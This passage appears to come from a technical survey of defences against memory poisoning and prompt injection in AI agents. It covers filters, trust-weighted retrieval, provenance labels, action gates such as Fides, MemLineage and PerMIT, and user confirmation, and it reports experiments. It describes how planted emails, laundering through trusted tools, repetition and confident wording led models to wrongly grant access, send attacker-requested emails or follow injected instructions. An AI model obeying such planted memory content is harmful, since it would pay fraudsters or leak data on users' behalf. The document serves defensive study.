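The request to retrieve low-integrity entries has to come from the user. If the model could retrieve them on its own, an instruction in today's email could make it fetch something that an attacker planted last month. A button outside the conversation would be the safest control. The program could also accept a typed request, as long as the model has not yet read any untrusted content in that session.

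A filter also limits label creep, because low-integrity entries can then taint only the sessions in which the user asks for outside material. Lowering an entry's rank or capping the number of entries doesn't have this advantage, because a single entry is enough to taint a session.

OpenClaw, one of the two agent systems in the MPBench tests, applies a related filter earlier. According to its documentation, it records an origin class for each piece of memory (owner, agent, untrusted or system) outside the text, so nothing written in the text can raise its trust level. When OpenClaw consolidates its notes in the background, it drops untrusted candidates before it builds the model's prompt. A tool with the right access can still write to the memory files directly, according to the same documentation.

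When the filter leaves entries out, the user has to know they exist in order to ask for them. If she wants to ring the plumber in March, the filter returns his old number and gives no sign that a newer one exists. She is no better off than under the refusal rule. The program could show her a fixed notice, such as "One entry from an email also matches", without giving the entry to the model. The notice would contain none of the sender's words, but people may learn to ignore it if it appears too often.

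### Lowering their rank

A rank penalty keeps every entry in the same search but gives low-integrity ones a worse score. Aegis adds up several terms, of which two matter here:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust) + other terms

Trust is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for ordinary entries from the user's own conversations. The other terms cover such things as an entry's age. If they are equal, an untrusted entry outranks an ordinary one when its lead in similarity is greater than

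0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

With Aegis's default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, the penalty can overcome a similarity lead of at most 0.175. The false entries led the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the penalty was too small to push them below it. The reader answered 38 questions correctly with the penalty and 36 without it. The p-value was 0.80, so if the penalty had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time.

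Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the limit to 0.544. This time the penalty raised accuracy to 0.475 (p = 0.0015), and a false entry ranked first for only 2% of questions.

The example of the plumber's phone number shows what the two settings do. Suppose the store holds the four entries below, including one from an email that a fraudster worded to match the question. The similarity values are invented, and the scores leave out the other terms.

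| Entry | Label | Similarity | Score, default weights | Score, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's number, from an email | Low | 0.87 | 0.522 | 0.392 |
| Plumber's new number, from his email | Low | 0.65 | 0.390 | 0.293 |
| Plumber's old number, from the user | High | 0.55 | 0.435 | 0.493 |
| Electrician's number, from the user | High | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

Suppose also that the program fetches two entries. By similarity alone, it would return the two emails, the fraudster's and the plumber's. With the default weights, the fraudster's email still ranks first, and the old number replaces the plumber's genuine email. With the stronger penalty, both emails drop out, and the program returns the old number and the electrician's number, which is irrelevant to the question. The fraudster's email ranks above the plumber's in every case, because both lose the same number of points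 and the fraudster's matches the question better.

Karunanidhi found the same problem on a larger scale by changing which entries carried the untrusted label. The table gives the accuracy for each version of the store.

| What the store held | No penalty | Default penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries, and no others labelled untrusted | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| False entries, plus harmless untrusted ones that did not contain the answers | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
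| No false entries, but the answers themselves labelled untrusted | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

The second row shows that the stronger penalty can work when most untrusted entries are harmless. But none of the harmless entries contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper bound on the benefit.

The third row is closer to the plumber's case, where the useful fact came from outside. With the penalty on, the reader received no entry containing an answer for any of the 120 questions, but it rarely made up an answer. In 96% of its replies, it said it had none. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an assistant whose users need outside facts for 10% of their answerable questions would fail on about that 10%.

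From these results, Karunanidhi argues that no trust weight of this kind is usable, since one strong enough to hold back a lie worded like the question will also exclude honest outside information. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment tried only two settings and one embedding model. Karunanidhi also describes the stronger penalty as outright exclusion, which is not quite right for the false entries, since they still filled 8.8% of the places in the original attack, or about 1.3 of every 15. To keep an entry out of a list of 15, the store needs 15 others with better scores, and some stores evidently had too few. The honest evidence in the third row disappeared completely, probably because nobody had written it to match the question.

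Other tests of trust-weighted retrieval are less informative. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) combines a write filter with retrieval that weights entries by trust and reduces that trust as they age. In one experiment, the write filter rejected all 23 candidate entries, so the retrieval step had nothing to filter.

### Capping how many may appear

Karunanidhi instead proposes capping the share of retrieved places that untrusted entries may fill. A program could search the two groups separately, fill most of the places with high-integrity entries and reserve a few for untrusted ones. An attacker could then no longer win extra places with better wording, and some places would always be open to honest outside facts. Karunanidhi has neither built nor tested such a cap.

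A cap on untrusted entries would have had to be below three to limit the main attack, in which false entries took three of the 15 places. Even a cap of one would have let one false statement through for each question. When the answers were labelled untrusted and carried no penalty, untrusted entries filled about half the places, so a tight cap would probably have led to more wrong answers, especially on questions that need facts from several sessions.

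A cap on low-integrity entries should help more when poisoned entries fill much of the search results. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence with mathematical guarantees, cites an earlier attack, MemoryGraft, in which 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 made up 48% of the search results. Limiting low-integrity entries to one result in ten would have removed most of the poisoned ones.

But a cap doesn't help the program choose between an honest outside entry and a hostile one. If one of the two places in the plumber example is reserved for low-integrity entries, the fraudster's number fills it and the plumber's new number is left out. The user's old number stays in the other place, so the assistant at least sees two conflicting numbers and has a reason to ask which is right.

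### Settling conflicts before retrieval

An alternative is to weigh conflicting statements against each other before anyone asks the question. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that does this. Instead of separate notes, Nous keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, for example 90% for the plumber's old number and 10% for a new one. Each incoming statement shifts these probabilities according to its reliability, a number from 0 to 1. A later search returns the resulting belief. Singh sets the reliability by this rule:

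reliability = the smaller of the provenance score and the content score

The provenance score depends on the channel, and the content score depends on how confident the wording is. Under this rule, confident wording can never raise a statement's score above its channel's score. This matters because an attacker controls the wording. Singh's content scorer gave false statements in an authoritative style an average score of 0.96, and hedged ones 0.25. Louck found a similar weakness in a defence that scored trust by content, which laundering attacks defeated 68% of the time.

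To test the rule, Singh simulated a belief supported by four trusted statements and an attacker who contradicted it up to 50 times through a channel with a provenance score of 0.2. In 400 trials at each setting, the false value never replaced the true one. With 50 false statements, the attack always succeeded against three other types of memory, which kept the latest value, kept the most common value, or judged reliability by content alone.

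Repetition didn't help the attacker because each repeat made the false value less probable in Nous's calculation. When there are two possible values and a statement has reliability r, Nous assigns the statement a probability of r of appearing if it is true and 1 − r if it is false. At r = 0.2, each repetition therefore multiplies the odds of the stated value by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. At 0.5, a statement has no effect. Above 0.5, enough repetitions will make the stated value win, and Singh reports that the defence fails once the channel's score exceeds about 0.55.

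The break-even point depends on the number of possible values, because the formula divides the remaining probability, 1 − r, among the alternatives. With n values, a statement counts as evidence for what it claims when r is greater than 1/n. For a fact with six candidate values, a score of 0.2 is above that point. Singh's simulated attacker pushed a single false value, so the limit of 0.5 may be too generous for something like a phone number.

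The rule also works against honest corrections. If the plumber really has changed his number and writes three times to say so, the odds of the new number fall to 1/64 of what they were. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest set of cases. A developer could soften this by never letting the reliability fall below the break-even point, so that an outside statement has no effect instead of lowering the odds of its own claim. The old number would still have the higher odds, but the plumber's emails would no longer raise them.

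The rule also fails against laundering, in which the attacker's statement passes through a trusted tool and takes on the tool's higher score. This attack succeeded every time in Singh's tests. It failed when the statement kept the low score of its original source, but Singh leaves the tracking this requires to future work. The tests were also synthetic, and every channel had the right score from the start.

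### Showing the label to the model

A program can also return low-integrity entries as usual but tag each one in the context window to show where it came from, as MemLineage does with its trust markers. This keeps outside facts available, but the protection depends on whether the model uses the tag when weighing the entry.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an assistant that grants or denies access to a computer system. One planted sentence caused the memory product Mem0 to record a user called Alice as an administrator, although she was only allowed to view files. All five models wrongly granted 72% of the requests when the memory had no tag, and still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% when it was tagged "unverified".

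Kwon also tried a stronger warning, which told the models not to trust the memory and to refer the decision to a human if it mattered. Wrong grants stopped almost entirely, but the models referred every request, even when the memory was correct. The memory was their only evidence, so the warning didn't help them tell a true entry from a false one.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from labels. Its benchmark has 350 pairs of conversations in which the same fact comes either from the user or from a source that can't authorise the later action. When the stored memory didn't show its source, seven models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a complete run from conversation to action, labels that a program predicted and stored with each memory cut the rate from 16.9% to 0.0%. The assistant completed about 40%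 of its legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

The difference may be partly because Zhan and colleagues' labels indicate what a memory may be used for, while the model has to infer this from "unverified". The choice of model probably matters too. For the complete run, Zhan and colleagues picked the model that had taken the fewest unauthorised actions in a preliminary test with correct labels. The 0.0% therefore shows what labels can achieve with a model that follows them, and another model might do worse.

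The wording of the entry also matters. In Kwon's tests, models largely ignored who had made a claim and responded to how certain it sounded. "Alice is probably an admin" led to far fewer wrong grants than a flat statement, but four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the flat statement. The natural tag for the plumber's number, "according to an email", is also a form of hearsay, so "The number may have changed, and nobody has checked this" should work better. When Kwon told the memory-writing model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, though an attacker can get around this by sounding certain from the start.

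A recent date can work against a label. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside the correct current information. Removing a heading that marked the text as notes increased how often the models followed the note by 23 to 39 percentage points, so a visible label has some effect. But dating the note later than the correct information increased reliance on it by 52 and 56 points in the two largest models. A fraudster's email about a change of number will nearly always be newer than the number the user gave herself.

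Tags are also vulnerable to repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeated information can overturn a model's preference for one source over another, and that prompting doesn't sufficiently correct this. Tags therefore seem safer when combined with a cap, which at least limits how often the model can see the same claim. The program could also recognise copies. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes records that can be traced through their parents to the original sources, so a claim copied through five summaries need not count as five sources. This works only if the list of parents is complete.

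A second source helped most in Kwon's experiments. When the assistant could also look Alice up in a reliable directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. The plumber's old number is not as good as a directory, since it may really be out of date, but the assistant can still compare it with the email. If the program always retrieves a low-integrity entry together with any trusted entry it contradicts, the assistant can give the user both numbers, say where each came from and suggest that she try the old one first.

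## Stopping low-integrity entries from triggering tool calls

Two conflicting phone numbers for the plumber do little harm if the user makes the call herself. But if the assistant can call him or pay his bill, the developer has to decide how much a low-integrity entry may influence those actions.

When the model requests a tool call, it fills in the tool's arguments, such as the recipient, amount and reference for a payment. Before running the tool, the program around the model makes a check called an action gate. The gate looks up the labels involved and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to the user.

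### Why the gate sits outside the model

The gate must work even when an attack has already manipulated the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on label-based security for agents, gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Telling the model to ignore commands in emails makes known attacks less likely to work, but nobody can predict how well it will work against new ones.

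Labels that only the model reads have the same weakness, as the tests of tagged memories showed. The central rule in *Memory security best practices*, which the memory vendor Zep wrote for its customers, is that a memory is evidence for a decision and never authorises an action. The customer's own application has to decide whether an action may run.

With a gate, the model still chooses which tool calls to attempt, but the program blocks any that the labels don't allow. The gate's decision depends only on the labels, so a developer can test it, but it can't distinguish a sensible request from a hostile one with the same labels.

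### One entry taints the whole session

The simplest gate uses the refusal rule's session flag to control tool calls instead of memory writes. Once any untrusted text enters the context window, including a low-integrity entry from memory, the session is untrusted until it ends, and the gate blocks every call to a consequential tool, meaning one that could do real damage.

If the user asks on Wednesday what the plumber's email said about his visit, the program retrieves the appointment and the session becomes untrusted. The assistant can still read out the time, because that needs no consequential tool. If she then asks it to pay the plumber's last bill, the gate blocks the payment, even if the money would go to the old account she supplied. If she had asked for the payment first, both requests would have worked.

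### The argument for a guarantee

Comparing two runs of the same session shows what the rule guarantees. The user's words, the trusted memories and the model's random choices are the same in both runs. Only the low-integrity entries differ, and in one run an attacker wrote them.

1. Until a low-integrity entry enters the context window in one of the runs, the model has the same text in both and requests the same tool calls.
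2. When the attacker's entry enters, the program marks that session as untrusted.
3. From then on, the gate blocks every consequential call in that session.
4. Every consequential call that did run therefore came before the attacker's text could influence it.

Under the session-wide rule, an attacker can end the list of consequential actions early but cannot add to it or change anything on it. Security researchers call it non-interference when one kind of input has no effect on a given kind of output. The rule falls slightly short of this because a planted entry can still stop a payment. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could write entries that match many questions and so disable the payment tool in many sessions.

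The argument depends on correct labels and on the order in which the program filters and ranks memories. If the program stores an attacker's sentence with a high-integrity label, the session stays trusted and the gate never activates. If it picks, say, the 15 best matches from the whole store and then drops the low-integrity ones, a hostile entry can push a trusted one out of the list without reaching the model, and the session still counts as trusted. To prevent this, the program has to drop low-integrity entries before it ranks the rest.

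The developer also needs a complete list of consequential tools. Payments and outgoing messages are easy to spot, but a tool that opens web pages can also leak data, because a manipulated model could put private information in the address it sends to an outside server. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of dangerous ones because the gate then blocks any tool the developer forgot. Microsoft's article suggests starting from the descriptions that tools already publish through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. A gate could always allow tools marked as read-only and closed to the outside world, and always ask the user about those marked as destructive. This works only if the descriptions are accurate.

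Every tool call must also pass through the gate. Microsoft and GitHub have added an experimental session label to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, but the label does not yet cover all tools, according to the same article.

The guarantee applies to a single session. Suppose the user opens the plumber's email and then says that his old account is closed. If the whole session has one label, the program stores her remark as a low-integrity entry. A later session that leaves out such entries may pay the old account. The email would then have affected the payment by keeping a true fact out of trusted memory, even though no untrusted text reached the later session. The finer labels on memory writes described earlier reduce this problem.

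A user can also carry the attacker's text past the gate. If the assistant reads out a false account number and the user types it into a new session, the program treats the number as the user's own input.

### Fides and the cost of a session label

This kind of gate comes from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security that tracks where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a system called Fides. The paper compares Fides with a plain assistant on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return.

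Without label checks, the plain assistant carried out 152 injected tasks. With a session label and checks before tool calls, it carried out none. That count excludes cases that Costa and colleagues considered harmless or wrongly scored after inspecting the benchmark's verdicts by hand. They also marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. This result therefore supports the argument above but doesn't test whether a developer would label the fields correctly.

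One banking task shows how data can be wrongly labeled as trusted. The user asked the assistant to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The program hid each transaction's subject line as untrusted but showed the amount as trusted, although anyone who sends a payment can choose its amount. The assistant changed the password because one amount was high, and the gate allowed it.

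The table shows the share of tasks that assistants running on GPT-4o, by now an old model, completed when nobody attacked them.

| Environment | No checks | Session label with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The session label interfered little with the travel tasks because the rules let many travel tools run in an untrusted session as long as no private data leaked. In banking, many tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file is enough to block the payment.

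Fides recovers some of these tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the context window. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to a tool, and the program fills in the text when it runs the tool. The session stays trusted because the model never reads the text. Working with variables is harder for the model, which probably explains the drop in the travel tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of those tasks instead of 41%.

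Some failures came from unnecessary lookups. In one Slack task, the assistant requested a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, and the list tainted the session. Low-integrity memories would also taint a session, so a session-wide gate works best with the filter described earlier, which leaves them out until the user asks for them.

### Do Fides's labels persist in memory?

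The labels do not persist on their own. In the 2025 design, the hidden variables belong to one conversation, and Ouyang and Hou say the labels are erased when a run ends. Costa and colleagues' formal model labels any stored data that a tool writes, so the same idea could cover long-term memory, but someone has to build a store that keeps the labels.

Microsoft released Fides in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that the gate's decision depends on everything the model has read so far in the current run. Microsoft describes how labels pass between messages and tools within that run, but not how to keep them in long-term memory.

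A developer who wants both has to save the label with each entry and reattach it on retrieval. Without the second step, the gate could fail. According to Microsoft's documentation, unlabelled tool output counts as untrusted by default, while other unlabelled content counts as trusted. An unlabelled memory that the model fetches with a search tool would taint the session, but the same memory copied straight into the context window could count as trusted. The May announcement gives the opposite default for tools, so a developer should check the installed version. Microsoft's general safety advice lists stored chat history among the places where an attack can enter.

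### Checking each argument

The session-wide rule blocks a payment to the old account because the model has read a low-integrity entry about an appointment. Under a finer rule, each argument of a tool call has its own label, and the developer decides which arguments need a trusted source. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the recipient of a message must come from trusted data, but the text may draw on a web search.

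For the plumber, a developer might write these rules:

| Tool | Argument | Sources allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Recipient's account | The user's request or a high-integrity entry |
| Payment | Amount | The user's request or a bill from an authenticated source |
| Payment | Reference | Any source |
| Calendar | Date and time | Any source, if the calendar entry keeps the low label |

The assistant may read out the appointment and put it in the calendar, but it can't use the account number from the email in the recipient field of a payment. It can still pay the old account, even with the email in the context window.

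The gate has to track where each argument came from. In Fides, this tracking is exact if the model passes a variable, because the program fills in the value and already has its label. A value that the model writes out itself gets the label of everything the model has read. MemLineage lets the model read the entries as text. Its gate then finds the marked entries that the call's arguments mention and applies that tool's rules about which sources may authorise which argument.

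Finding a mention in text is less reliable, since a model can reformat a number or join it from two pieces. A gate that blocks only values matching an untrusted entry would let an account number disguised this way through. The gate can stop it by accepting only values that match a trusted source, because the disguised number matches nothing. Ouyang and Hou's rules for individual tools can work this way, since they list the sources that may authorise an argument.

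### MemLineage's five verdicts

MemLineage's gate can respond to a tool call in five ways. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's bill, and the memory store holds both the old account the user provided and the new one from the email.

| Verdict | What the gate does | Result for the plumber's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs the call, because no untrusted entry supplied a sensitive argument | The model proposed the old account, and the payment goes there |
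| Deny | Refuses the call and tells the model that untrusted content is involved | The model proposed the new account, and no money moves |
| Ask the user | Holds the call until the user decides | She sees the request before any money moves |
| Strip and retry | Removes the untrusted entries from the prompt and has the model try again | The model no longer has the email and probably proposes the old account |
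| Repair and retry | Replaces only the untrusted argument with a value from a trusted source and records both | The gate swaps the new account for the old one and pays |

The developer chooses in advance which of the last four responses to use when a call fails the check. Repair also requires a trusted value for the same argument, so if the email were the only source for the account number, the gate would deny the call.

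If the model has already repeated the new account number in one of its own messages, stripping the original entry leaves that copy behind. The program also has to strip everything the model wrote after reading the entry.

Repair is risky for this bill. If the plumber really has changed banks, the gate sends the money to an account he no longer uses, and the assistant may tell the user only that it has paid. Repair is suitable when the trusted source is also current, such as an invoice fetched directly from the bank. When a newer email gives a different account from the trusted entry, it is better to ask the user.

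### Influence on which tool the model calls

Checking arguments doesn't catch an entry that influences whether the model makes a call at all. Suppose the email also says that the last bill is overdue and that the assistant should pay it at once. The user only asks when the plumber is coming. The model reads the entry and pays the bill, using the old account the user gave it and the amount from a genuine invoice. Every argument came from a trusted source, but the model made the payment because of the email.

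The attacker may gain little from that payment, but the same gap could lead the assistant to pay a bill twice or pay the electrician instead of the plumber. A tool that empties the mailbox may take no arguments, so a gate that checks only arguments has nothing to check.

MemLineage's finer rule has this gap because it allows a transfer whose values come from a trusted bill even when untrusted notes are in the context. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, allowing the transfer was correct because the user had asked for the payment.

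Fides can close the gap because it labels the choice of tool separately from the arguments. The choice of the payment tool is trusted if the model made it without reading any untrusted text, but once the model has read the email, the choice is untrusted and the gate can block it. For memory, this suggests that the program should first load only high-integrity entries, let the model pick the tools from those and the user's request, and then add low-integrity values as hidden variables.

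This order fails when the right action depends on what the untrusted text contains, as in "If the plumber has moved the appointment, tell my neighbour." Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as this kind. For these tasks, Fides can have a second model read the text. The second model has no tools, and the main model receives only its answer, which the program can force into a fixed form such as yes or no.

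Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, so a developer could let it influence a consequential tool call. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a wrong message to the neighbour, but less so if a yes to "Is the bill due today?" triggers a payment, because the sender of the email then decides when the assistant pays.

Their formal guarantee is similarly limited. It concerns secrecy and covers data that the program copies into a call, but not what an observer can learn from which calls the assistant makes. They consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the assistant has read something secret. The session-wide rule imposes the equivalent ban for integrity, and the drop from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking gives an idea of how restrictive that is.

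A developer can set different requirements for different tools. For payments and deletions, the gate should require both the choice of tool and the arguments to be trusted. For a calendar entry, checking the arguments is probably enough.

### MemLineage against scripted attacks

Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage without a language model. A script simulated both the attacker and the agent, so each attack either always succeeded (1) or always failed (0).

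| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry under the agent's own key | Summary of a hostile document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MemLineage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is scripted, so these are not success rates in the usual sense. Ouyang and Hou reran it 1,000 times and got identical files. The table confirms that the parts work together as designed. Signatures keep out unknown writers, and stopping the last two attacks also requires the program to trace an entry's origin. The table doesn't show how often the attacks would succeed against a real model, or how well MemLineage would work against an attacker who adapts.

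### Tests with live models

Ouyang and Hou then ran the two-session summary test described earlier with real models. In the second session, the assistant retrieved its summary of a supplier's document and was able to send an email that the attacker wanted. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, no email went out in 20 trials. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates, 11% to 47% and 0% to 16%, overlap slightly. A second model, gpt-5.4-mini, sent the email in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage, while gpt-5.2 never attempted to send it.

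The zeros are unsurprising, because the gate blocks the call whatever the model outputs, provided that the label is right. They mainly show that the label survived one summary in the setting where every retrieved item counts as a source. The other figures show how often attacks succeed against an undefended model, which depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier run with one trial per case, gpt-5.3-codex resisted every attack without any defence. Ouyang and Hou attribute this to the test's user message, "any query", which gave the model no reason to act.

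They also tested the gate in AgentDojo on six combinations of three banking tasks and two attack goals. The attack placed the attacker's goal in the data as a to-do item. They then repeated the test with an assistant, labeled "gullible" in the table, that they deliberately set up to treat records in tool output as trusted instructions.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Refused calls per run | Attacks on the gullible assistant | Tasks by the gullible assistant |
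|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.17 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The clearest evidence for the gate comes from the gullible assistant, which obeyed all six attacks when undefended. The gate stopped all six. Strip and retry was safe but clumsy, because the model often returned to the same untrusted instruction and the gate had to block it again.

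The differences in completed tasks are much weaker evidence. Repair and denial differ by one task, and for denial with the ordinary assistant, Ouyang and Hou report four of six tasks completed in their results but two of six in their discussion. If two is correct, denial stopped the attack, but the assistant completed no more tasks than it did with no gate.

Repair also relied on information that a real assistant would lack. AgentDojo doesn't record which data may authorise a payment, so Ouyang and Hou took the trusted bill details from the benchmark's own correct answers. This meant the correct value was always available when the gate replaced an attacker's. A real system would need invoices from the bank or an approved contact list, correctly labelled on arrival, and its trusted value might be out of date. AgentDojo also has no memory across sessions, so these runs test the gate but not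 the labels in a memory store.

### Effects on legitimate use

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with two cruder defences in scripted tests to measure how much the gate hinders an honest user. One withholds all stored memories from the later session, and the other marks the whole context as tainted as soon as anything untrusted enters it. All three defences blocked the three attacks.

They then tried four harmless uses of memory. In two of them, the assistant sent an email on the strength of the user's own stored instruction or a note derived from a trusted entry. In the other two, it answered a question from an outside document or from a stored summary of one. MemLineage and whole-context taint allowed all four. Withholding memories allowed none, not even the ones based only on what the user had said. (This is harsher than the refusal rule, which leaves memories from clean sessions usable.)

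Whole-context taint did so well on the four tasks because none of them combined untrusted text with a consequential action. The 13 mixed cases mentioned earlier combined the two in bank transfers, emails, file access and posts to online services, and whole-context taint blocked all 13 actions. Checking each argument blocked the attacker's value in every case and still completed nine of the actions, because either a trusted source had supplied the values or the gate could replace the attacker's values with trusted ones. The gate blocked the action when outside text was the only source for a sensitive value.

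Ouyang and Hou wrote both the 13 cases and the two defences, which are simplified versions that each represent a type of mechanism, so "nine of 13" is not an estimate for everyday use. Mixed cases are probably common for an email assistant, though. If the user asks it to pay a known bill after it has read the morning's mail, the session-wide rule always refuses, while a check on each argument can allow the payment to the account the user gave.

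## Asking the user to confirm at the moment of use

If the plumber really has changed banks, the check on each argument blocks every payment to his new account, however long the entry stays in memory. This is because the new account number exists only in an email. Four of Ouyang and Hou's 13 mixed cases ended this way.

Louck measured the effect of switching off the part of TMA-NM that lets an untrusted entry gain authority. No attack succeeded either way, but the share of ordinary tasks completed, averaged over eight models, fell from 96% to 77% without that part. The lost tasks required acting on outside information, so the size of the drop depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains.

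Confirmation at the moment of use lets low-integrity entries leave their tier. The program pauses the action and asks the user to approve the low-integrity entry that led to it. MemLineage's gate has a verdict for this, but designers must also decide what the question says and what a "yes" permits afterwards.

### Asking at storage or at use

The program could ask when it stores the entry. The user has probably just dealt with the email, so she can recall whether she expected it. But she has to decide without knowing what the assistant will do with the information. "Remember Dave's new account number?" sounds harmless, and a "yes" in March might authorise a payment in June. The program would also ask three questions about the plumber's email, one for each fact, even if the assistant never used those facts.

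If the program waits until use, it asks her one question, about a payment of £180 to a particular account, so she can see what is at stake. It doesn't need to ask about the appointment if the assistant only reads it out. But the email may be weeks old by then, and she may have forgotten or deleted it. The program therefore has to keep enough with the entry to show where it came from, ideally including a copy of the email.

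### How PerMIT handles a confirmation

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that treats as trusted only what the user types or confirms. A protected model plans and calls tools but cannot read untrusted text, while a separate reader model can search that text but has no tools. The protected model works with a handle, a name that stands for text it cannot see, as with the hidden variables in Fides.

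A payment to the plumber's new account would go like this:

1. The assistant searches the mailbox. The program stores the emails as untrusted text and tells the protected model only that the search has run.
2. Some weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber £180. The protected model requests his account number, and the reader model searches the untrusted text for it. The reader has to copy the number exactly and name the entry it came from.
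3. The protected model receives a handle. It would receive the same handle if the reader had found nothing, so the handle reveals nothing about the hidden text.
4. The protected model calls the payment tool with the handle in the recipient field.
5. The program holds the call. It shows the user the account number word for word, along with its source, the tool and the task.
6. If she refuses, no money moves. If she accepts, the program makes a new copy of the number, labels it "confirmed" for the payment tool, and runs the call with exactly those characters.
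7. The original email stays untrusted. For later payments, the protected model can read the confirmed copy and use it without another question. If it wants to put the number into an outgoing email, the program asks again, because the user accepted it only for payments.

Making a new copy limits the approval to what the user confirmed. If the program changed the label on the stored email instead, approving the account number would also approve everything else in the email.

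A user who only wants to know when the plumber is coming doesn't have to confirm anything, because the program can show her the text without passing it to the protected model. If the model has to plan around the appointment, for example to move a meeting, she can confirm the text for "reasoning". This lets the model read the text but not use it in a sensitive tool, PerMIT's term for a consequential one.

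PerMIT needs five labels to keep these permissions apart:

| Label | What gets it | Can the protected model read it? | Use in sensitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | What the user types | Yes | Any tool |
| Confirmed | A copy of a value the user accepted | Yes | Only the tool she accepted it for |
| Agent-composed | Notes by the protected model | Yes | None on the strength of this label |
| Untrusted | Tool output, pasted text and the reader's summaries | No, it gets a handle | Only after confirmation |
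| Community-confirmed | Shared entries that enough users have accepted | Yes | Only the tool they accepted it for |

Treating pasted text as untrusted partly closes a gap described earlier, in which the user carries an attacker's account number into a new session herself. The number keeps its low-integrity label if she pastes it, but it still counts as her own if she types it out.

PerMIT also mostly avoids having to estimate how much an email influenced the protected model's notes, because that model never reads the email. The exception is text the user has confirmed for reasoning. If the user carelessly accepts a hostile summary, the model can read it, and nothing marks its later notes as tainted. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such a summary can mislead the model and can also reach tools outside the sensitive group without another confirmation.

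### Two prompts for the same payment

Suppose the user has asked the assistant to pay the plumber, and the program shows her this:

> Proceed?

The user remembers asking for the payment, so she clicks "Yes". The program records her approval, but she has never seen the account number. A friendlier question from the model, such as "Dave has updated his details. Shall I pay him now?", would be no better. If the model has read the email, the sender may have influenced the wording.

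A useful prompt shows what is about to happen and where the doubtful part came from:

> Pay £180 to account 5520 7314?
>
> This account number comes from an email that arrived on 3 March. Nobody has checked it.
>
> Sender's name, as given in the email: Dave's Plumbing
>
> Account you entered yourself in November: 8816 0925
>
> Options: Don't pay yet / Pay the November account / Pay the new account

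The program has to build this prompt itself, using the same value it will pass to the payment tool. The date should be the arrival time recorded by the mailbox, since a sender can write any date in the message. The sender's name has its own line because the sender wrote it. PerMIT also separates the two kinds of information, showing facts the program can verify in one area of the screen and claims an attacker may have written in another.

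The conflicting older value may be the most useful line in this prompt, though Jiang and colleagues don't list one among the things their prompt shows. Without it, the user sees an unfamiliar account number and has nothing to compare it with. Kwon found something similar in tests of models, which made the right decision once they could check a doubtful memory against a reliable second source. The user still can't tell from the prompt whether the new account belongs to the plumber, but choosing "Don't pay yet" gives her time to call him on his old phone number.

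When several emails contain an account number for the same person, PerMIT shows a list of candidates with short previews. An attacker can make a preview look reassuring, so the program marks every preview as unverified and displays the full value before it asks for approval. A preview therefore can't hide a different number, though it might influence which candidate the user picks.

### What the proofs assume about the user

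PerMIT's main guarantee, called Action Integrity, is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user either typed verbatim or accepted in that exact form for that exact tool, at or before the call. This holds whatever the attacker writes and whatever the two models do.

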